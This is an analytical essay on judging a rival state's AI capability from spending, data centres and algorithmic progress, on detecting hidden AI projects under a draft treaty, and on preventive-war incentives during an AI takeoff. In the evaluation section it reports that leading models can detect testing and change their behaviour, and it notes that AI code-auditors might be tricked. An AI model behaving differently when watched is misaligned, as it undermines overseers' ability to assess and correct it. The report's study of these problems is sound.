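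## Judging a rival's AI capability from its spending and hardware

Analysts estimate how far one AI developer trails another by comparing models that both have released. A government that fears a secret takeoff abroad has no test scores for the models that worry it most, so its analysts must start from what is visible from outside, such as budgets, buildings and power lines. They must then estimate how many chips the rival has, what share of the chips' time goes to training, how good the training methods are, what the resulting model can do, and how much it speeds up further research. Each estimate depends on the one before it, so the errors multiply.

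### From money and power to chips

A rival's spending gives only a rough estimate of its hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group assesses data centres, puts the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of power that the computing equipment can draw. About $26 billion of this buys servers and network equipment, and the rest pays for buildings, land and utilities. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion. A budget of $100 billion would buy 2.3 gigawatts at the older price and 2.6 at the newer one. Actual costs also vary with the type of chip, the buyer's negotiated discount, and local wages and taxes. A state may also hide part of its budget or announce money that it never spends.

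Buildings are more informative, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Satellite images show the equipment that removes the heat, and Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity from features such as the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its estimates of computing power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

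Analysts make larger errors when they confuse one kind of equipment with another. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but each can house tens of thousands of chips.

To get from power to chips, an analyst divides by the power each chip draws, with an allowance for the equipment around it. Epoch AI often uses an allowance of 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts for computing, and chips that draw one kilowatt each, would hold about

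$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000\ \text{W}}{1{,}000\ \text{W} \times 1.74} \approx 57{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true number could be from 41,000 to 80,000. The analyst also has to guess the type of chip. Epoch AI usually infers it from what the company was buying about three months before the site opened. This would be harder to do when the buyer is a government using front companies.

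A whole country is harder to assess than a single site. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the world total is probably between 1.3 and 3.3 times what the database lists. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but they have to search for sites that a rival is trying to hide.

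### How much of the computing goes into training

A satellite image cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing or who is using them. The chips may be training a model, running experiments or serving customers, and the company using them may be renting them under a secret contract. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to serving users or training finished models.

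Even a correct figure for the computing used to train a model can mislead analysts about its capability. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as its best model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) argues that its final training run very likely took less computing than its predecessor's. Most developers once used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for post-training, which refines the model afterwards. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason at length, which made post-training much more productive.

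In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total cost. But finding the cheaper method took many experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research computing probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, though both figures rest on press projections. A foreign analyst who tracked only the final training runs would have thought OpenAI was cutting back. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training computing again, so the break in the pattern may have been temporary.

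Deciding which computing counts toward a model's training is also hard. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, the computing used to train the large model arguably belongs in the small one's total.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that training compute became a reasonable proxy for capability because outsiders can detect and measure it and few companies make the chips. But developers can now also get better results by letting a trained model work longer on each problem. The paper suggests instead using a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it, and concedes that this is imperfect too. An analyst abroad would rarely know either amount. A data centre where thousands of copies of a model do AI research might look the same from above as one that serves customers.

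If an analyst can say only that training takes between a tenth and a half of a rival's computing, the estimate gains a fivefold range of uncertainty. That range alone is wider than the usual error for a single building.

### How fast training methods improve

Two developers with identical hardware can get very different results from it. Analysts allow for this by estimating effective computing:

$$\text{effective computing} = \text{physical computing} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

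Suppose a government had a source inside a rival's project, lost the source 18 months ago, and has seen no new data centres since. The rival has the same hardware, but its methods have improved. Published estimates of how fast methods improve include 3, 16 and 60 times a year. Over a year and a half, these rates multiply the rival's effective computing by

$$3^{1.5} \approx 5, \qquad 16^{1.5} = 64, \qquad 60^{1.5} \approx 465$$

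Better satellite images would do nothing to narrow this range.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and it roughly matches the eight-month halving time that security researchers use. The two higher rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. For each of a series of scores on a general index of AI models, Scher tracked how the smallest amount of computing used to train a model that reached it fell between 2023 and 2025.

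Scher's rates for the different scores ranged from a factor of about 2 a year to about 30,000. The median was 16, and an average using weights he chose was about 60. The highest rate arose partly because Grok 3, the first model to reach that score, took a great deal of computing to train, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Scher's best guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

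Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a less direct method. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability scale for 179 models. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computing *F* as follows:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much capability extra computing buys, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share methods. They got an average *k* of 0.168, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

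$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data to estimate *k*. Using one family alone gives a rate of 4× a year, and using another alone gives 20×. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1× to 50×.

Scher measures how much cheaper it becomes to reproduce a capability that already exists. A follower may progress faster than the leader did because it can train on the leader's answers and knows that the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues instead tried to isolate improvements in training itself by leaving out distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers.

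A critic who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought Scher's figures were too high even for followers, because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests, and because newer models often do more computing when they answer, which training costs leave out. The critic agreed, however, that threefold was too low.

An analyst should choose a rate that suits the rival. Scher's kind of estimate suits a follower trying to match a model others have already built, but it is much less suited to a secret project trying to surpass every existing model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that distillation lets a developer match an existing model with less computing, but does not let it surpass the best models with the same computing. Applying the multiple of 465 to a leading rival would therefore exaggerate what it could do.

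Epoch AI's best guess is an improvement of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Over 18 months, that compounds to about 32 times, with an interval of 3 to 350.

Multiplying hardware by efficiency is also accurate only if a better method helps every developer equally. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage of other methods also grows with the size of the training run, a stolen method helps a rival with many chips more than a rival with few.

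### From computing to capability

Errors shrink at the next step, because capability rises with the logarithm of computing. The value of *k* that Ho and colleagues found gives a rough idea of what the 18 months might be worth:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Growth in effective computing | Rise in capability score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.28 |
| 16 times | 64 times | 0.70 |
| 60 times | 465 times | 1.03 |

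On the same scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The rival has covered about a quarter of the distance between those two models at the slowest rate and nearly all of it at the fastest. The leading models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year, so the analyst's uncertainty equals about 16 months of progress. In a one-year takeoff, an error that large could lead the analyst to mistake a rival that has finished for one that has not started. The calculation is only an illustration, since it combines rates and a value of *k* from different methods.

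If the rival releases a model, analysts can use the model to check their estimate. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is relatively easy to judge roughly how capable a widely used system is from its answers and its effects on the economy. For a secret project, a government would need spies, leaks, whistleblowers or interviews with staff.

Even a spy with access to a developer's own test results might not learn how capable its model is. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve easily. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A government that stole the weights and tested them without that software could badly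 underestimate the model's capability.

Tests also become unreliable when models get too good for them. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and it said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

Models can also distort their own test results. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. A developer might then underestimate a dangerous ability or think a model is safer than it is.

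A single score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming test, but worse on one that used images. A foreign government would care about particular abilities, such as hacking or AI research, and a rival might be far ahead in one while its average looked ordinary.

### Whether AI has begun to speed up a rival's research

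Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden acceleration to test whether a capability scale could reveal it. When the pace of progress doubled for every model, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. Detection took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up, which is closer to one country pulling ahead. In simulations with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

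An alarm with that error rate is weak evidence. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's research has suddenly accelerated, and suppose the method never misses a real case. After an alarm, the chance would be only

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.38} \approx 23\%$$

When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024, just below the doubling they had set as their threshold. They think the spread of reasoning models explains why progress after September 2024 was faster than the earlier trend, so a real acceleration need not mean that AI systems have taken over the research. The method also needs scores for many models, and a developer that kept its best models for its own use would not supply scores for them.

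A government could instead try to calculate whether a rival's research is likely to lead to an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI explains that this depends on the returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far doubles algorithmic efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. In the standard model, automated research leads to an intelligence explosion if the returns are greater than 1. Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

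Some of those estimates assume that methods improve threefold a year. Epoch AI thinks that assuming tenfold improvement instead would make the estimated returns to research several times higher. But part of the improvement came from larger training runs rather than research, which would make the true returns lower. An analyst who overestimates how fast methods improve may therefore overestimate both what the rival can do now and how likely it is to have an intelligence explosion.

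### Two wrong estimates of Soviet strength

During the Cold War, American analysts made large errors in both directions when they judged Soviet weapons from resources and industry. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its forecast in a memorandum three weeks later, on 20 September, while other officials were still analysing radioactive dust that an Air Force plane had collected.

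The error arose partly because American officials underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. Soviet forces had taken more than 100 tons of uranium compounds from Germany, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied more. The forecasters also did not know that Klaus Fuchs had handed over the plutonium bomb design, which spared Soviet scientists some of the work.

The "missile gap" was an error in the other direction. In August 1958 a US intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25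 launchers. Historians now usually put the number at four. The Soviet Union could have built many more of its first missile, but it was unwieldy, and Soviet leaders preferred to wait for a better one.

An analyst judging a rival's AI capability could make either mistake. A stolen training method would help a follower as Fuchs's drawings helped Soviet physicists, and counting chips would not reveal it. An analyst who assumes that a rival uses every large data centre to train the best model it can would repeat the reasoning behind the missile gap. Either error could also affect a decision to attack.

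Such mistakes about AI would be harder to correct. The bomb test left radioactive dust in the air, and long-range missiles needed launch sites that a satellite could photograph. An intelligence explosion might leave no physical trace outside a data centre that analysts already knew about.

### When visible hardware is enough

The uncertainty about methods would matter less if every serious AI project needed a very large building. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that states can probably see much of one another's AI work as long as the best models need many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

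Some evidence suggests that large-scale computing will stay necessary. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances in algorithms took large amounts of computing to develop and validate. If that remains true, a rival would need big data centres to discover better methods as well as to use them.

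New data centres also take time to build. The sites Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. A government that watched for large cooling systems could therefore expect months of warning before a rival greatly increased its computing power.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that limits on hardware would no longer matter if software alone could drive a takeoff. The case for relying on hardware would then fail. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing power would greatly slow progress, but still sees a roughly 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a single year.

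A government can learn the most from a rival's hardware when the rival has very little of it. To match a leader with 100 times as much computing, a rival would need methods 100 times as efficient. If methods improve threefold a year, its researchers would have to be about four years ahead of the leader's. Even if methods improve 60-fold a year, they would have to be 13 months ahead. A country with so little computing is unlikely to win a race unless it steals the leader's model weights.

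For a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing, the required head start falls to about two years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast one. One good discovery could plausibly give the rival that lead, particularly if the rival keeps it secret. If two countries both have large data centres, an observer cannot tell from chip counts which is closer to an intelligence explosion.

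## Searching for hidden AI projects

A count of a rival's chips is accurate only if the observer has found all of them. A government may suspect that a rival runs an undeclared data centre, or that its researchers are testing methods an agreement forbids. It can search from outside with satellites, intercepted communications and spies. If the rival has signed an agreement, inspectors may also be able to read sales records and walk through buildings. Such inspections are a form of verification, which means checking that a state keeps to a limit it has accepted.

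### Hidden data centres

Whether a search succeeds depends mostly on the size of the site. Analysts often measure size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how each search method performs as a site shrinks.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small, so a row of them stands out in a satellite photograph. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, an operator can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

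One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a rival can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records can also reveal a site, because a data centre uses almost as much power at night as during the day. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same, and a site with 100 chips would be hard to pick out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. A state can also generate its own power off the grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

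Better chips make all of these methods weaker. The computing that chips deliver per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, which over five years comes to

$$1.6^5 \approx 10.5$$

A 10-megawatt building, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could then hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

Chip records avoid this problem because they track chips rather than buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their sales records cover nearly all of these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But sales records don't always show where the chips are running, and smuggled chips drop out of the records altogether.

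Finding datacenters takes longer. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that by November 2025 Epoch AI's public search had covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The search focused on large sites that nobody was trying to hide.

Workers and suppliers can reveal some projects that other methods miss. A data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and specialised parts, and anyone involved may talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes that inspectors look for hidden rooms in data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the designs of nuclear facilities. Inspectors would still struggle to find a site that is underwater or otherwise well concealed if the people running it kept it secret.

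### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so untraced chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project's size, before accounting for the chance of detection. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide. That is only 0.25% of the world's computing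 power, but several times more than Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could easily hide today.

The estimates differ partly because they describe different years. As the world's stock of chips grows, the same untraced percentage amounts to more chips.

How quickly a hidden project is detected matters, as well as its size. The deal in *AI 2040* would leave both countries with huge numbers of chips, so a country that broke it could advance very quickly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* therefore lists quick and reliable detection as the plan's first challenge.

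*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it finds that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its scheme involves installing verification hardware in data centres, which helps only at sites inspectors already know about.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed public plan for finding chips is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.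 Developers could do smaller runs freely. For further training of existing models, the limit would be 10²³ operations.

The draft would require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft gives each country 120 days to find and declare its clusters, but an appendix sets a more realistic timetable that starts with the largest.

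| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | Target for registering all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, the deadlines nearly match the training times, so a cluster that officials registered on schedule would have little or no time to finish a banned run. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, however, could reach the limit in about 34 minutes. The deadlines are also only targets, and no inspectorate has tried to meet them.

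Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They worry most that a government will deliberately undermine the search in its own country, since domestic officials would do most of the searching.

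The draft's tenth article is meant to catch such a government. Countries would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other intelligence tools, and not to hide things from them. Countries would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. If credible evidence pointed to a suspicious site, the coalition could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

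A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. This voting rule is a serious weakness because either country could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country would get no evidence from the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenged state has no right to refuse, although no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

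### Hidden research

Limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips could do after one year what would previously have taken 48. The draft agreement therefore also bans some research on AI methods and on more efficient chips.

Research is much harder to find than a data centre. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data and algorithms. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in his later paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The study found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind these models with less than 8 H100-equivalents. A group with that much hardware would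 be under the draft agreement's limit of 16 and would not have to declare anything.

Two facts make hidden AI projects easier to find. Many ideas fail at scale, so a team eventually needs more chips to be sure that its ideas work. Few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 measures, of which eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at declared chips and three at stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would do the most to expose covert projects.

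A whistleblower can reveal what a project is for, which satellite images can't show. Scher suggests paying for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Offers of payment or asylum are less tempting to people who believe in the project, and a small team has fewer people who might talk.

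Intercepted messages and financial records may show that someone is hiring AI specialists or renting chips, but they reveal little about a group that communicates carefully and already owns its hardware. Searches of offices and computers can uncover notes and experiment logs, since researchers usually record their work, but inspectors first need to know where to look.

Officials can also monitor researchers. The draft agreement would let them interview people who used to do restricted work and track where those people are employed. Scher and colleagues think a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work, so tracking many of them is feasible. If several left public life at the same time, it would be a clue, like the missing fission papers Flyorov noticed. But researchers also retire, start companies and move into other fields. Interviews can test these explanations, although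 scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening people.

Scher would place resident auditors inside declared organisations and use AI systems to check the organisations' code for forbidden research. He concedes that the AI systems might be bad at this or that someone might trick them. Signed statements from employees would be cheap, but a competent violator could easily produce false ones.

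He also proposes reviewing all training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A team that found a better method in secret would want to use it on a large cluster, and reviewers could find it there. They would miss a team that had its own hidden data centre. Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains in ability, but nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

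Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort that goes into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative. The estimate applies much better to companies and academics, who fear prosecution, than to a secret state project whose staff are following orders.

Automating AI research would remove most of the evidence that comes from people, such as defections, job changes and conversations with spies. A covert project would then need computing power but very few people, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression.

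### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose one rival in ten has a hidden project. A certain warning sign, such as a group of well-known researchers disappearing from view, appears in 80% of real cases and 20% of innocent ones. Once the sign appears, the probability of a hidden project is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20} \approx 31\%$$

The rival is still more likely to be innocent than guilty, because innocent rivals are nine times as common. Even a modest false alarm rate therefore produces more false alarms than true ones. If the sign appeared in only 5% of innocent cases, the probability of guilt would rise to 64%.

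Two signs of the weaker kind would also raise it to 64%, but only if they were independent. If both came from the same informant, the second would add almost nothing.

False alarms also use up inspections. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold a small data centre, and a screening method wrongly flags 5% of them, or 50 buildings. At the draft agreement's limit of 20 inspections a year, inspectors would need two and a half years to clear them.

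A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is no hidden project. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the IAEA's safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. If a search for AI projects had the same chance of detecting a hidden project, finding nothing would lower a 10% probability that one exists to about 1%. If the chance of detection were only 50%, the probability would fall only to about 5%.

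### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found no violation, but Iraq was working on a bomb at the time, partly in other buildings at the same complex. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, and inspectors found more than 20 after the war.

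One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium used huge electromagnets. The United States had used the same method in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned it as inefficient, so analysts did not expect to see it again. A defector described the work in 1991, and inspectors then photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

US intelligence made the opposite error in October 2002, when it judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

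Much of the nuclear case against Iraq rested on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most US agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. A country with no nuclear programme could easily want such tubes, so treating attempts to buy them as a sign of one would produce many false alarms.

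The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. US agencies had almost no direct access to him, and he later admitted inventing the story. Analysts believed other sources supported his account, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of those sources a fabricator.

A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the surprise of 1991, when analysts learned they had missed a real Iraqi weapons programme, contributed to their later mistake of too quickly assuming there was another. They took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. They had also lost their best source of information when UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq for failing to cooperate with the inspectors.

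Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

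## When a state gains by attacking first

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a preventive war. No Iraqi attack was imminent, but the US government feared what Iraq might be able to do later. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI could likewise decide to attack while it still has a fair chance of winning.

### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are disputing a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would do 0.2 of damage to each. Each state can then expect 0.3 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.3.

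James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight rather than settle. They may disagree about who would win, because each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. But they can also fight when they agree about the odds, because of what is called the commitment problem. If one state is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more later, and it has no way to bind itself to today's terms.

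German leaders had such a fear in 1914. Russia was expanding its army and expected to finish in about 1917. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war soon, while Germany could still win it. Russia could have promised never to use its larger army against Germany, but Germany could not have enforced the promise. Historians disagree about how much this fear helped cause the war.

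### A simple model

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. The winner of a war would keep the whole prize from then on, but the war would do lasting damage that lowers each side's payoff by *c* a year. The declining state would win with probability *p* if it fought now, or *p* − *D* if it waited a year. It values each year at *d* times the year before, where *d* is slightly less than 1.

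Fighting now is worth *p* − *c* a year. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole of this year's prize. From next year on, the rival need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is *p* − *D* − *c*, or nothing if fighting would be worse than nothing. The declining state therefore gains by attacking if

$$p - c > (1-d) + d\,\max(0,\; p - D - c)$$

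This year has a weight of 1 − *d* because that is its share of the value of all the years together.

Suppose *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2. War now is worth 0.3. If the balance of power stayed the same, waiting would be worth 0.37, so the state would not attack. If its chance of winning were about to fall by 0.1, waiting would be worth only 0.28, so it would attack. The state gains by attacking first when the fall is greater than about 0.08.

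The speed of the change matters as much as its size. The declining state attacks if its chance of winning drops by 0.4 in a single year, but not if the same drop takes ten years, at 0.04 a year, because the rival can then offer enough each year to make up for that year's loss. A takeoff that lasts months is therefore much more dangerous than one that lasts decades, even if both end with the same balance of power.

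This model follows Fearon's and assumes that the rising state will drive the hardest possible bargain later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a condition for war that holds however the two sides bargain. The rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so the declining state can get at most *p* − *D* + *c* in later years. If we use that in the formula instead of *p* − *D* − *c*, war becomes unavoidable only if the fall exceeds about 0.48. Between 0.08 and 0.48, peace depends on how well the declining state expects to do in later negotiations.

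Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the states in Powell's model fight even though each knows everything about the other. Good intelligence about a rival's AI programme would not remove this cause of war.

### Nuclear retaliation and the fear of domination

A war with a nuclear-armed state would do far more damage. If *c* rises to 0.45, fighting now is worth only 0.05 a year. Waiting is worth at least 0.1, because the state can have this year's prize even if it gets nothing afterwards. Even the largest shift in power would therefore not make an attack worthwhile. The same is true in this example whenever *c* is above 0.4.

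But the model so far values domination at 0, so a dominated state merely loses its share of the prize. Leaders might fear much worse. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the use of an AI advantage to undermine another country's very survival. Suppose leaders value this at −1 a year, and expect it whether they submit or lose a war. With *c* = 0.45, and a shift *D* of 0.5 that would leave the declining state no chance of winning later, fighting now is worth

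$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) - 0.45 = -0.45$$

and waiting is worth

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$$

Both are bad, but attack is now the better choice.

| Yearly cost of war (*c*) | Yearly value of domination | Shift (*D*) above which attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 0 | None |
| 0.45 | −1 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | −1 | None |

Fear of domination can therefore make attacking worthwhile even when war would be very destructive. In the last row, however, war is so destructive that even a state expecting the worst does better to wait. A full nuclear exchange would surely belong in that row. Leaders who feared domination would be most tempted to attack if they thought they could keep the war limited, for example by destroying a few data centres without provoking a nuclear response.

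These figures also assume that leaders are certain of what will happen. Patell and Guest list three things a US adversary might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to trample others. Suppose that if any of these turned out to be false, the two states would go on sharing the prize equally. With *c* = 0.45, attack then pays only if the chance of domination is above 74%. An adversary that was 80% sure of each point, given the ones before it, would put the chance at

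$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 51\%$$

and would not attack.

### Whether the stronger state can promise restraint

The United States could try to reduce an adversary's fear by promising restraint. The promise would not need to be fully convincing. In the example, even an adversary certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage would hold back if it thought the chance of trampling was below 74%.

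A state can make a promise more believable by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word, which international relations scholars call "tying hands". For example, a president might declare publicly that the United States will never use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not mind if their government broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it. Foreign governments punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that dominated them all would have little to fear from that.

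A government's intentions can also change. An adversary might believe the current president but worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to anyone who held it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible. Some of the most effective might need technology that does not yet exist. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that only the United States will gain the new capabilities, but more feasible if adversaries have realistic doubts.

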